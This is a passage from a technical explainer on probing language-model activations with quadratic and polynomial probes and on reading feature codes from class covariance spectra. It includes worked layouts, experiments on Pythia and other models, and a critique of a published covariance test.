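*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the LEACE theorem from linear probes to polynomial probes. A polynomial probe of degree N is a constant plus a weighted sum of products of up to N coordinates, where a coordinate may appear more than once in a product. Linear probes have degree 1 and quadratic probes have degree 2. A moment of order n is the average of a product of n coordinates, again allowing repeats, so the averages of x₁² and x₁x₂ are both moments of order 2.

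By the theorem, if every moment up to order N is the same in both classes, no polynomial probe of degree N has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. The proof adds one step to the proof for linear probes. The class average of a polynomial score depends only on the moments up to order N, so if these are the same, both classes have the same average score. Quirke and Belrose also prove the converse for a group of losses that includes cross-entropy. For these losses, if no polynomial probe of degree N does better than the best constant guess, the moments up to order N are the same in both classes.

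For quadratic probes, the condition amounts to the two classes having equal means and equal covariances. Layouts B, C and D violate it. In B, the average square is 1 in one class and 9 in the other. In C, the average of x₁x₂ is −1 in one class and +1 in the other. In D, the average square of each coordinate is 0 in one class and 2 in the other.

Layout E satisfies the condition because, in both classes, every coordinate averages 0, every square averages 1 and every product of two coordinates averages 0. The best quadratic probe on E would therefore output a constant. The classes first differ at order 3, where x₁x₂x₃ is always −1 in class 1 and +1 in class 0, so one cubic term is enough to separate them.

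As in the linear case, accuracy can be better than the loss suggests. The score

1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

is +1 at all four class 1 corners of E and −1 at three of the four class 0 corners. At the remaining corner, (1, 1, 1), it is +7. Its accuracy is 87.5% and its AUROC is 0.75, which are the highest values any quadratic score can reach on E. Its cross-entropy is 1.15, though, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess, so minimising cross-entropy would not lead to it.

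Lee and Kondor ran a version of E on two models from Pythia, a family of small open language models. The inputs stated whether each of three letters, A, B and C, was true or false. Linear probes read each letter's truth value perfectly. They then fitted polynomials to the three probe scores to predict a three-way XOR. At all six layers they tested in each model, the AUROC was 0.42 to 0.48 for degree 1, at most 0.68 for degree 2, and at least 0.999 for degree 3.

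Quadratic probes can fail even in two dimensions. If six points are spaced evenly around a circle with alternating labels, each class forms an equilateral triangle, and the two triangles have the same mean and covariance. Lee and Kondor tested such circles with 2N points for every N from 2 to 8. Polynomials of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while polynomials of degree N reached at least 98.5% accuracy.

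A trained network may use information that no quadratic probe can find. Quirke and Belrose edited the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that every class had the same mean and covariance, and then trained networks on the result. They measured how hard the data were to learn by the area under the learning curve, where lower means easier. For a plain feedforward network, the area rose from 7.14 on the original images to 11.41 on the edited ones. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, it fell from 5.09 to 1.67, so the edited images were easier to learn. This is probably because the editing transformed each class differently, which left traces of the label in higher-order moments. The experiment shows that equal means and covariances can hide a label from every quadratic probe while a network learns it easily, but it doesn't show that natural images contain that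 much higher-order information.

### Squares depend on the choice of axes

Rotating layout C by 45 degrees puts class 1 on the vertical axis at (0, ±√2) and class 0 on the horizontal axis at (±√2, 0). A squared-activation probe, which was at chance before the rotation, now separates the classes perfectly. Since a rotation neither adds nor removes information, the earlier chance accuracy was due to the choice of axes.

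Lee and Kondor argue that a good family of probes should not depend on this choice. If two models produce identical outputs through a linear final layer, then under mild conditions an invertible affine map x → Mx + t takes one model's last hidden activations to the other's. This map can rotate, stretch and shift the activations, so a single neuron in one model may correspond to a mixture of neurons in the other. A family of probes is affine-stable if every score it can compute from the original activations can also be computed by a probe in the same family from the mapped activations.

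A theorem shows that very few families of score functions are affine-stable. If a family of continuous score functions is affine-stable, closed under addition and scaling, and has finitely many free weights, then it either contains only the zero function or consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree 1 case and full quadratic probes are the degree 2 case, so no affine-stable family of this kind lies between them.

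An affine-stable family of scores that contains one square, such as x₁², must contain every quadratic score. Rotations and stretches turn x₁² into x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)², and subtracting x₁² and x₂² from (x₁ + x₂)² leaves the cross term 2x₁x₂. A shift turns x₁² into (x₁ + 1)² = x₁² + 2x₁ + 1, which adds a linear term and a constant. Squared-activation probes fail on layout C because they lack the cross terms, and on the shifted layout B because they lack the linear terms.

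To test this numerically, Lee and Kondor fitted probes to a quadratic target in 64 dimensions and then applied random affine maps. They rewrote the full quadratic probe for the new coordinates, and its scores matched the old ones to about eleven decimal places. A sparse probe that used only 50 squares and products, and had to use the same 50 terms in the new coordinates, did far worse than a constant guess.

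Retraining makes the problem much milder. On activations from Pythia-70m, reduced to 29 dimensions, the experimenters retrained each probe after each of 20 random affine maps. A probe using squares and linear terms had an average AUROC of 0.978 over five features, only slightly below the 0.985 of the full quadratic probe, which also includes cross terms.

The argument for affine stability is also weaker in some layers. The result about models with identical outputs covers only the last hidden layer. Directly after a ReLU, the neurons' axes are not arbitrary, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the squares of single neurons are a more natural choice there. The theorem also does not rule out every other kind of probe. A small neural network with a trainable first layer can absorb any affine map, but the sum of two such networks generally needs a larger network, so the theorem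 does not cover this family of probes.

### Parameter counts and low-rank probes

A full quadratic probe on d neurons has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 weights, which grows with the square of the width.

| Probe | 64 neurons | 768 neurons | 5,120 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 65 | 769 | 5,121 |
| Squares and linear terms | 129 | 1,537 | 10,241 |
| Rank-1 quadratic | 196 | 2,308 | 15,364 |
| Full quadratic | 2,145 | 296,065 | 13,114,881 |

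Lee and Kondor took 44 minutes to fit a full quadratic probe at width 512 and 38 seconds to fit a linear one. They could not fit a full quadratic probe at width 768 within their computing budget. Quadratic probes can also overfit. A probe with more weights than examples can usually fit even random labels, so its score means little without controls.

One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first, usually by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the greatest variance. In *One axis and two features*, a quadratic probe for "country" had an AUROC of 0.86 on two components and 0.973 on eight, where it has only 45 weights. But the classes may not differ in the directions with the most variance. When Lee and Kondor tested whether a word was singular or plural at width 1,024, a quadratic probe on 64 components had an accuracy of 0.855, while a linear probe on all the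 neurons had 0.929.

The other remedy is to restrict the matrix A. A low-rank quadratic probe uses a small number R of products of projections:

s(x) = Σᵣ αᵣ (uᵣ · x + bᵣ)(vᵣ · x + cᵣ) + w · x + b.

With R = 1 the formula has one product, which is enough for layouts B and C. In B the two projections are the same, and in C one is x₁ and the other is x₂. Layout D needs two products, x₁² and x₂², to measure distance in every direction. An affine map changes the vectors and constants in the formula but not the number of products, so low-rank probes are affine-stable even though they are not closed under addition.

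Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a similar probe from weighted squared projections, λᵣ(uᵣ · x)², and added higher powers up to the fifth. They fitted the linear part first, froze it, and then added one degree at a time, so any improvement over the linear probe must come from the added terms. On a test set of harmful and harmless prompts, the full probe raised the F1 score for Gemma-3-27B from 88.03 to 88.86. The gain ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 points across four models, which suggests that a linear probe already captures most of the information about harmfulness that these probes can detect. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a related low-rank probe to capture how activations vary together across the tokens of a single text.

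### A gain for agreement and none for number

A subject and a verb agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement has the form of an XOR code. Lee and Kondor tested whether quadratic probes detect agreement better than linear ones. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied each to a subject and to a verb, and gave the resulting 60 scores to three further probes. The table shows the AUROC of these three probes on held-out pairs.

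| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic probe includes every rank-1 probe as a special case, so its lower test scores must come from how it was fitted. It had to learn weights for 1,830 squares and products from only 4,000 training pairs, and its AUROC on the training data was at least 0.995. The rank-1 probe's training score was never more than 0.03 above its test score.

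The linear probe did much better than the 0.5 it would get on layout C, possibly because singular words are more common than plural ones. Most agreeing pairs would then be two singulars, while every disagreeing pair has one of each, so the class means would differ.

Using probe scores instead of raw activations made a large difference. On the raw activations of the two words, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, and one that also used products had 0.69 to 0.72. The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the probes couldn't exploit signs that the two words belonged together, but the network also never processed the two words together. The experiment therefore shows that agreement is an XOR of two properties that linear probes can read, but it can't show that Pythia computes agreement or stores it as an XOR code.

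Lee and Kondor found a smaller gain from a quadratic probe when the label was whether a model either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Given one probe score for the request and one for the response, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.906 and a rank-1 quadratic probe reached 0.976.

Quadratic terms did not help a probe tell whether a single word was singular or plural, as would be expected if the feature were encoded by class means. At width 512, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 0.919 for a linear probe, 0.920 with squares added and 0.917 for the full quadratic probe.

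### How much a difference in spread can explain

In practice, two classes with bell-shaped distributions that have the same centre but different widths rarely give a high AUROC for a squared projection, so a high AUROC does not by itself show that the classes are distributed this way.

Suppose both classes are Gaussian with mean 0 along one axis, with standard deviation σ₁ in class 1 and a larger σ₀ in class 0. Draw one example from each class, and divide each by its standard deviation to get z₁ and z₀. The pair (z₁, z₀) comes from a round cloud in the plane, so every direction is equally likely. The square ranks the two examples correctly when σ₀|z₀| > σ₁|z₁|, which holds when the direction of the pair is within arctan(σ₀/σ₁) of the z₀ axis. Since that angle can be anything from 0 to 90 degrees with equal probability,

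AUROC = (2/π) · arctan(σ₀/σ₁).

If class 0 is three times as wide as class 1, the angle is 71.6 degrees and the AUROC is 71.6/90, or 0.80. The AUROC rises slowly as the ratio of widths increases further.

| σ₀/σ₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the square | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.976 |

The rise is slow because a centred Gaussian is densest at its centre, however wide it is, so some points of the wide class always fall among those of the narrow class.

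Separate clusters don't have this problem. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to layout B, class 0 is about 2.7 times as wide as class 1. Two Gaussians with those widths would give an AUROC of 0.78, but the actual AUROC is 0.998 because class 0 has almost no points near the centre.

The formula applies to a single axis, but a quadratic probe can combine several. If class 0 is three times as wide as class 1 along two independent axes, the sum of the two squares has an AUROC of 0.90. With four such axes, the AUROC rises to 0.97. A quadratic probe that scores 0.97 could therefore reflect a few separate clusters or modest differences in spread along several axes.

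*One axis and two features* reports a score of 0.976 for "country" from a single axis, so combining axes cannot explain it. To produce that score, two centred Gaussians would need widths that differ by a factor of about 27. Separate clusters are more plausible, and a histogram of each class's projections would show whether they exist.

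## Reading the code from the covariance spectrum

When the class means are equal, a quadratic probe can beat a constant guess on cross-entropy only if the class covariances differ. A researcher can therefore skip the probe, with its hundreds of thousands of weights, and compare the two covariance matrices. The number of nonzero eigenvalues of their difference is the number of axes along which the classes differ in spread, and the sign of each eigenvalue shows which class is wider along that axis.

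### Computing the spectrum

The first step is to subtract from each activation the mean of its own class. The second is to estimate the two covariance matrices, Σ₁ and Σ₀, and take the covariance difference

D = Σ₁ − Σ₀.

For any direction u of length 1, uᵀDu is the variance of class 1 along u minus the variance of class 0. D multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a number, the eigenvalue, which equals this difference in variance along that eigenvector. A positive eigenvalue means that class 1 varies more in that direction, and a negative one means that class 0 does. The spectrum is the list of all the eigenvalues.

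A mean code can look like an XOR or magnitude code if each class isn't centred on its own mean. Suppose every class 1 activation is (2, 0) and every class 0 activation is (0, 2). The classes have no spread, so D is zero. Without centring, the difference between the classes' average products has eigenvalues +4 and −4, which is the pattern of an XOR code. Centring on the overall mean works only if the classes are equally common. If 10% of the examples in layout A belong to class 1, centring this way leaves an eigenvalue of 12.8, which looks like a magnitude code.

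D measures absolute differences, which can be a poor guide to how well a direction separates the classes. A direction with variances of 110 and 100 has an eigenvalue of 10, but for Gaussian classes the squared projection has an AUROC of only 0.52. With variances of 1 and 0.1 the eigenvalue is 0.9 and the AUROC is 0.81. The generalised eigenvalue problem

Σ₁v = λΣ₀v

finds ratios instead. Along each solution v, the variance of class 1 is λ times that of class 0, so λ = 1 means no difference.

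The ratios also don't depend on the choice of axes. An affine map x → Mx + t transforms means and covariances separately, and each covariance Σ becomes MΣMᵀ (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022, *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*). If M is invertible, every λ stays the same. The eigenvalues of D can change in size, but the numbers of positive and negative ones stay the same and equal the numbers of λ above and below 1, respectively.

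The ratio requires Σ₀ to be invertible, so with few examples one again has to keep only the leading principal components or add a small constant to the diagonal. Cao and Haralick (2008), in *Affine feature extraction*, add 0.001 and recommend comparing one class with the pooled data instead of with the other class, which is numerically more stable.

### The signature of each layout

In layout C, the class 1 corners lie on one diagonal of the square and the class 0 corners on the other. Class 1 has a variance of 2 along its diagonal and 0 along the other, and class 0 has the reverse, so the eigenvalues of D are +2 and −2. The table gives the spectra of all five layouts. Its last column assumes noise with standard deviation 0.5 in every coordinate of both classes. This noise cancels in D, but without it λ would be infinite along one diagonal in layout C.

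| Layout | Class means | Eigenvalues of D | λ with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mean code | differ | 0 | 1 |
| B. Magnitude code | equal | −8 | 0.14 |
| C. XOR code | equal | +2, −2 | 9, 0.11 |
| D. Disc and ring | equal | −2, −2 | 0.11, 0.11 |
| E. Three-way parity | equal | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Reading the table backwards, from a spectrum to a code, is less certain, because several codes can share a spectrum.

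| Non-zero eigenvalues | Simplest code, if the means are equal | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One | Magnitude code along one axis | A few extreme examples in one class |
| Several with the same sign | Magnitude code within a subspace | Several separate magnitude codes, or a class with more varied content |
| Two with opposite signs | XOR code | Two magnitude codes, with a different class wider in each |
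| None | No second-order code | Three-way parity or another higher-order code |

A pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs is the most ambiguous, because an XOR code is also a difference of two squares on axes turned by 45 degrees. A property that depends on a single coordinate can also produce such a pair. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 2, and class 1 consists of the points whose first coordinate exceeds √2 in absolute value. A point with a large first coordinate must have a small second one, so the eigenvalues are +2.55 and −2.55.

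Many language models rescale activations to a nearly fixed length before each processing step, which constrains the eigenvalues of D. These eigenvalues add up to the difference between the classes' average squared distances from their own means. If all activations have the same length and the class means are equal, the sum is zero. A magnitude code along one axis then can't produce just one nonzero eigenvalue, because eigenvalues of the opposite sign must balance it. In a wide layer, though, there may be many of these balancing eigenvalues, each too small to notice.

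An XOR code also looks different when the two variables it combines are unbalanced. Suppose the two coordinates of layout C are independent and each is +1 in 75% of cases. Most agreeing pairs are (+1, +1), so the class 0 mean moves to (0.8, 0.8) while the class 1 mean stays at the origin. The eigenvalues become +2 and −0.72. Without centring they would still be +2 and −2, so centring has moved part of the XOR code into the difference of means.

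When features overlap, the eigenvectors are harder to interpret than the signs of the eigenvalues. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) models the features in an activation as independent within each class, each with a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and variance depend on the class. Under this model, D is the sum of (σ₁² − σ₀²)vvᵀ over the features, where v is a feature's direction. If two features lie 45 degrees apart and σ₁² − σ₀² is 1 for each, the nonzero eigenvalues are 1.71 and 0.29, and the leading eigenvector lies halfway between the two features. The number of nonzero eigenvalues matches the number of features, but neither eigenvector is the direction of a feature.

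### From covariances to a quadratic probe

For Gaussian classes, the densities give the matrix A of the optimal quadratic score and show how it depends on D. Up to a constant, the logarithm of class k's density at x is

−½(x − μₖ)ᵀΣₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ) − ½ log det Σₖ.

Subtracting the class 0 expression from the class 1 expression gives the log-likelihood ratio. Its squared terms are xᵀAx with

A = ½(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹) = ½Σ₀⁻¹DΣ₁⁻¹,

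and its linear weights are w = Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀.

The generalised eigenvectors split this score into separate squares. If both means are at the origin and each vᵢ has a length that gives class 0 a variance of 1 along it, the log-likelihood ratio is

s(x) = ½ Σᵢ [(1 − 1/λᵢ)(vᵢ · x)² − log λᵢ].

A direction with λ above 1 gets a positive weight, so a large projection onto it favours class 1. Cao and Haralick discard directions with λ = 1 because they contribute nothing. They also connect the eigenvalues to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. When the means are equal, each direction adds ½(λ + 1/λ − 2) to the symmetric version of the divergence, so directions with λ = 9 and λ = 1/9 are equally useful, adding about 3.6 each.

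Even for Gaussian classes, D and A generally have different eigenvectors. Suppose two neurons have variance 1 and correlation 0.8 in class 0, and class 1 adds independent variation with variance 1 to the first neuron. The only non-zero eigenvalue of D is 1, and its eigenvector is the first neuron's axis, where the extra variation lies. The corresponding eigenvector of A is along (1, −0.8), the best direction for detecting that variation, because subtracting part of the second neuron removes shared noise. The variance ratio between the classes is 2 along the first neuron and 3.8 along (1, −0.8), which raises the AUROC of the squared projection from 0.61 to 0.70.

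A matrix A fitted by logistic regression can differ further from the Gaussian formula. In layout B the formula gives A = −4/9, but the squares separate the classes perfectly, so the fitted weight grows until a penalty or the end of training stops it, and only its sign is informative. Fitting A on too few examples also makes it reflect noise, as happened with the full quadratic probe for subject–verb agreement.

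The probe's matrix A and the covariance difference D must agree to some extent. When the class means are equal, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to A at the best constant guess is −p(1 − p)D, where p is the share of class 1. The loss is convex, so any quadratic probe that improves on the constant guess must have tr(AD) > 0, meaning that the products of matching entries of A and D have a positive sum. In one dimension, the fitted weight must therefore have the same sign as the variance difference.

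The sign of D and the fitted weight on the square can both be misleading at once. Suppose class 1 is at ±2, while 99% of class 0 is at 0 and the remaining 1% is at ±30. The variances are 4 and 9, so D is −5 and the fitted weight on the square is negative. But if we compare a random point from each class, the class 1 point has the larger square 99% of the time, so the fitted probe has an AUROC of 0.01. A histogram of the projections would show the problem.

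### Older forms of the method

Fukunaga and Koontz (1970) adapted a relative of principal component analysis to tell two classes apart in *Application of the Karhunen-Loève Expansion to Feature Selection and Ordering*. Zhang and Sim (2007) explain how the transform works in *Discriminant subspace analysis*. It rescales the data so that the two classes' matrices add up to the identity. The matrices then have the same eigenvectors, and their eigenvalues along each one add up to 1. The direction along which class 1 varies most is therefore the one along which class 0 varies least. Eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to λ = 9.

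The Fukunaga–Koontz transform uses average products without first subtracting the means, so differences in means can affect its spectrum. In *A statistical analysis of Fukunaga-Koontz transform*, Huo (2004) connected the transform to quadratic discriminant analysis, the Gaussian classifier derived above, under certain assumptions. Huo speculated that a more general link would be hard to find.

Researchers who study electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) use the centred version, which they call common spatial patterns. Imagining a hand movement weakens a rhythm over the opposite side of the brain. The filtered signal swings around zero, so a weaker rhythm lowers its variance but does not change its mean. *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis* (Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that takes a few generalised eigenvectors, often three, from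 each end of the spectrum and classifies the log variances along them. In one study, 12 of 14 novices could control a cursor in their first session.

Variance is easier to estimate from an EEG trial than from a single activation, because each trial contains many time points. If one class has three times the standard deviation of the other, a single squared value gives an AUROC of 0.80, while the sum of ten independent squared values gives more than 0.99. A success rate from EEG therefore does not show how accurately one could classify a single activation with the same eigenvalue.

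Neuroscientists use a similar pair of tests to learn what makes a neuron fire. *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, by Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, explains both. The first compares the mean of the stimuli that preceded a spike, called the spike-triggered average, with the mean of all stimuli. It misses a neuron that responds equally to a pattern and its negative, just as comparing class means misses a magnitude code. The second, spike-triggered covariance, detects such neurons by identifying directions in which the stimuli before a spike have more or less variance than stimuli in general. *Dimensionality reduction in neural models* (Pillow and Simoncelli, 2006) combines the two tests in a single information-theoretic method.

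According to Schwartz and colleagues, the covariance method is guaranteed to converge on the right directions only if the stimuli are Gaussian and the neuron's response changes their variance. An experimenter can choose Gaussian stimuli, but a researcher studying a hidden layer has to use the activations the network produces. The circle example shows how the shape of their distribution can add an eigenvalue.

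Recent work on language models uses the same mathematics for other purposes. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) compares variation that changes a text's meaning with variation that preserves it. In one example from a Llama model, the largest of the 32 ratios generally rose with depth. Quirke and Belrose used covariance differences for erasure, repeatedly projecting out the direction in which some class's covariance differed most from the average. Their exact quadratic erasure had added new traces of the label. This method can't, because it applies the same projection to every input, but it leaves some of the original quadratic information in place.

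### What pure noise looks like

Sample covariances can differ a great deal even when the true ones are equal. Suppose we estimate a covariance in d dimensions from n examples, and its true eigenvalues are all 1. When d and n are large, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory puts the sample eigenvalues between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². With 50 dimensions and 100 examples, they run from about 0.09 to 2.9. The table gives this range and the corresponding ranges for D and λ, for two classes with identical distributions in 50 dimensions.

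| Examples per class | Eigenvalues of one covariance | Eigenvalues of D | λ | Smallest true λ above 1 that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 to 2.9 | −2.2 to +2.2 | 0.07 to 13.9 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 to 1.50 | −0.64 to +0.64 | 0.52 to 1.91 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 to 1.15 | −0.20 to +0.20 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 1.1 |

Noise in D produces largest positive and largest negative eigenvalues that are about equally far from zero, so pure noise looks like an XOR code to anyone who checks only the two ends of the spectrum. The range for λ also applies to any shared covariance, round or stretched, because λ doesn't depend on the axes.

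The last column gives the true variance ratio at which a single direction's sample eigenvalue leaves the noise range. With 100 examples per class, a direction in which class 1 has three times the variance of class 0 would go undetected. Larger ratios can be detected, but the sample eigenvalue overstates them, so a true ratio of 9 would produce a sample λ of about 22. Most of the difficulty comes from searching 50 dimensions at once. If a researcher knew the direction in advance, a ratio of 3 would be easy to detect with the same data, because the logarithm of the sample ratio would be more than five standard errors from zero.

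For real activations, a permutation test like the one for class means gives the noise range. One subtracts each class's mean before shuffling the labels, then compares the largest and smallest eigenvalues with those from the shuffled data. To estimate the size of a difference, one finds the eigenvectors on training data and measures the variance ratio along them on held-out data. Blankertz and colleagues warn that using the test examples to find the directions makes a classifier look far better than it is.

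A single example can dominate the spectrum. In one person's EEG data, the leading eigenvalue came mainly from one trial in which one electrode had a very high variance. The two classes had the same median variance along that eigenvector. One remedy is to compute the variance for each trial and compare the medians of the two classes. For activations, this means comparing the median squared projection onto the eigenvector in each class.

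### A covariance test on two language models

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared class covariances in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and BERT-large-uncased, an older language model from Google. They used 100 sentences per class and averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence. The three pairs of classes were computer science versus Shakespeare, information security versus the theory of computation, and hateful versus non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US presidential election.

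They reduced the activations to 50 principal components and computed the normalised Frobenius distance

F̃ = ‖Σ₁ − Σ₀‖ / [½(‖Σ₁‖ + ‖Σ₀‖)],

where ‖Σ‖ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times to obtain a p-value. The table also gives their cosine ratio, the average cosine distance between classes divided by that within classes, where 1 means no separation.

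| Pair and model | Cosine ratio | F̃ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare, GPT-OSS | 1.406 | 1.238 | < 0.001 |
| Computer science and Shakespeare, BERT | 1.487 | 1.267 | < 0.001 |
| Security and theory, GPT-OSS | 1.358 | 1.268 | < 0.001 |
| Security and theory, BERT | 1.505 | 1.195 | < 0.001 |
| Hateful and non-hateful, GPT-OSS | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.025 |
| Hateful and non-hateful, BERT | 1.012 | 0.492 | 0.130 |

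Ponde and colleagues conclude that neither the means nor the covariances reliably distinguish hateful from non-hateful tweets. For the covariances, this is a reasonable description of the p-values. The GPT-OSS result (p = 0.025) is borderline, because if there were no difference, at least one of two independent tests would give a p-value of 0.025 or lower about 5% of the time. Adding an instruction to classify the text raised the p-values to 0.058 and 0.165.

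The size of F̃ means little without the shuffled values, because chance alone can make it large. With 100 Gaussian examples per class, two classes with identical distributions and equal variance in all 50 dimensions would have an average F̃ of about 0.8, or 0.9 if the principal components are computed from the same examples. The average would be lower if the variances were unequal. Chance would produce values of 0.416 and 0.492 if the activations varied equally along roughly 8 and 12 directions, respectively. The four academic results, at about 1.2 or more, are well above what chance would produce even with equal variance in all 50 dimensions.

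Ponde and colleagues do not mention subtracting the class means before shuffling the labels, but this step affects the p-values. Each shuffled group contains points from both classes, so without this step the distance between the class means adds variance to both groups. This extra variance mostly cancels in the numerator of F̃ but not in the denominator, so the shuffled values are too small. Suppose two classes each have variance 1 in every direction of a 50-dimensional space, and their means are 6 units apart. The real labels would give an F̃ of about 0.82 and the shuffled ones about 0.62, so the test would almost always give a false positive for a difference in covariance.

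This problem would affect the academic pairs most, since their means are far apart. Their F̃ values are high enough that the conclusion probably still holds, although the p-values may be inaccurate. The tweets' means are almost the same, so adding the missing step would hardly change their results.

A second piece of evidence is weaker than it appears. Ponde and colleagues split the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two classes into parts due to the means and the covariances. For the tweets, the covariances account for 93–94%, which they take to confirm that the means contribute essentially nothing. But two samples of 100 from the same 50-dimensional Gaussian would give about 96%, because estimating a covariance matrix produces much more noise than estimating a mean. The split therefore doesn't show whether the small difference between the classes lies in their means or their covariances.

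Ponde and colleagues' claim that the collapse extends to the full shape of the distributions is also too strong. F̃ combines all 50 dimensions, so it can miss a difference along one of them. If class 1 had three times the variance of class 0 along one axis of a round cloud, F̃ would rise only from about 0.82 to 0.85. The test also covers only the final layer and cannot detect higher-order codes. The researchers acknowledge the small samples and the restriction to one layer and call their findings indicative. F̃ discards the signs of the eigenvalues, so it cannot distinguish a magnitude code from an XOR code even where it shows a difference, as for computer science and Shakespeare.

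## Telling an XOR code from a magnitude code

A pair of eigenvalues with opposite signs can come from an XOR code or from two magnitude codes. Both can describe exactly the same points, so estimating the covariances more precisely would not distinguish them. Choosing between them requires a second feature with a known meaning. It also requires a clear definition of "XOR", because researchers use the word for three different things.

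### A label, an arrangement or a stored result

A label can be the XOR of two other labels. For example, subject–verb disagreement is the XOR of whether the subject is plural and whether the verb is plural. This is a property of the data, so it holds for every network, trained or untrained.

An XOR code is an arrangement of activations, as in layout C. If the network has already computed the XOR and stored the result along a separate direction, that stored XOR is a mean code, and an ordinary linear probe can read it.

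The Boolean label check tests only the relation between labels. Given a label y and two candidates a and b, it counts how often y equals a XOR b and confirms that all four combinations of a and b occur. The check is easy to pass, because for any y and b, we can define a as y XOR b. The relation is also symmetric, so in the Othello example, colour is the XOR of ownership and turn, and ownership is the XOR of colour and turn. The check is therefore useful only if a and b have their own meanings, chosen in advance, and a linear probe can decode each of them.

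### The same points on turned axes

Turn the axes of a plane by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Then

x₁x₂ = (u² − v²)/2.

The left side is the product that defines an XOR code, and the right side compares two magnitudes. In layout C, class 0 lies on the u axis and class 1 on the v axis, so "the two coordinates agree" and "u is further from zero than v" always pick out class 0.

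Suppose x₁ records whether the subject is plural and x₂ records whether the verb is plural. Layout C is then an XOR code for agreement. If instead u records a review's sentiment and v its formality, class 0 contains strongly positive and strongly negative reviews in a neutral style, and class 1 contains neutral reviews in a very formal or very casual style. Layout C is then two magnitude codes, with class 0 wider along u and class 1 wider along v. The four points are the same in both cases, and only the meaning of the axes differs.

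The eigenvalues of the covariance difference can help tell the two codes apart. If the two features in an XOR code have strengths p and q and perpendicular directions, the nonzero eigenvalues are +2pq and −2pq, which are equal in size even when one feature is much stronger than the other. A magnitude code on a single axis has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so a pair with equal size and opposite signs is evidence against it.

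Balance is weak evidence either way, though. Two magnitude codes can balance by coincidence, and an XOR code can be unbalanced if its feature directions aren't perpendicular. For two feature directions of length 1 at an angle θ, the eigenvalues are −2(1 + cos θ) and +2(1 − cos θ), or −3 and +1 at 60 degrees. Whitening with the covariance of both classes together makes the directions perpendicular and restores the balance if the noise is small and all four combinations are equally common.

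### The slice test

In the slice test, we fix the value of a second feature and check whether a linear probe can then read the first. Among the points in layout C with x₂ = +1, class 1 is at x₁ = −1 and class 0 is at x₁ = +1, so a linear probe separates them perfectly. A probe also separates the classes perfectly when x₂ = −1, but in the opposite direction. The differences between the class means in the two slices cancel in the full data, so the overall class means coincide.

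Layout B also passes the slice test if the second feature is the sign of its only coordinate. Among positive values, class 1 is at 1 and class 0 at 3, and among negative values the order reverses. If the coordinate is sentiment, the test separates mild from strong opinions within positive reviews and within negative ones. Passing the slice test therefore doesn't distinguish an XOR code from a magnitude code.

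The two codes differ in the angle between two directions: the difference between the class means within a slice, and the direction along which the second feature varies. These directions lie along the same axis in B and are perpendicular in C. The table gives the results with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every coordinate.

| Layout | Second feature | AUROC without slicing | AUROC within a slice | Angle |
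|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | sign of the coordinate | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0° |
| C | sign of x₂ | 0.5 | 0.998 | 90° |
| C | sign of u | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0° |
| D | sign of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0° |

In the first two rows, every point has a definite sign before noise is added. In the other two, some or all points start on the dividing line, and the noise determines which slice they fall into. The two rows for C again show how much the result depends on the axes, since slicing by agreement's ingredients gives an XOR code and slicing by u gives something that looks like a magnitude code.

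The test is harder to apply to a ring. Cutting layout D in half leaves a half-ring whose ends lie directly above and below the central cluster, so a straight line can't cleanly separate the half-ring from the cluster. Cutting it into quarters works, because the line between the ends of each quarter-ring passes well clear of the centre. But this needs two extra features instead of one, and a shell in more dimensions needs even more. A researcher would rarely have meaningful labels that happen to cut a shell this way.

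Coding the second feature as g = +1 or −1 and multiplying every activation by g combines the slices into one test. In layout C, this moves all of class 1 to (−1, +1) and all of class 0 to (+1, +1). The result is a plain mean code, so the centroid test can use all the data at once. In layout B, the same step turns each value into its absolute value, so class 1 moves to 1 and class 0 to 3.

With real activations, each slice should first be shifted so that the midpoint of its two class means is at the origin. Otherwise, any offset common to all activations changes sign with g and looks like a class difference if the class and g are correlated.

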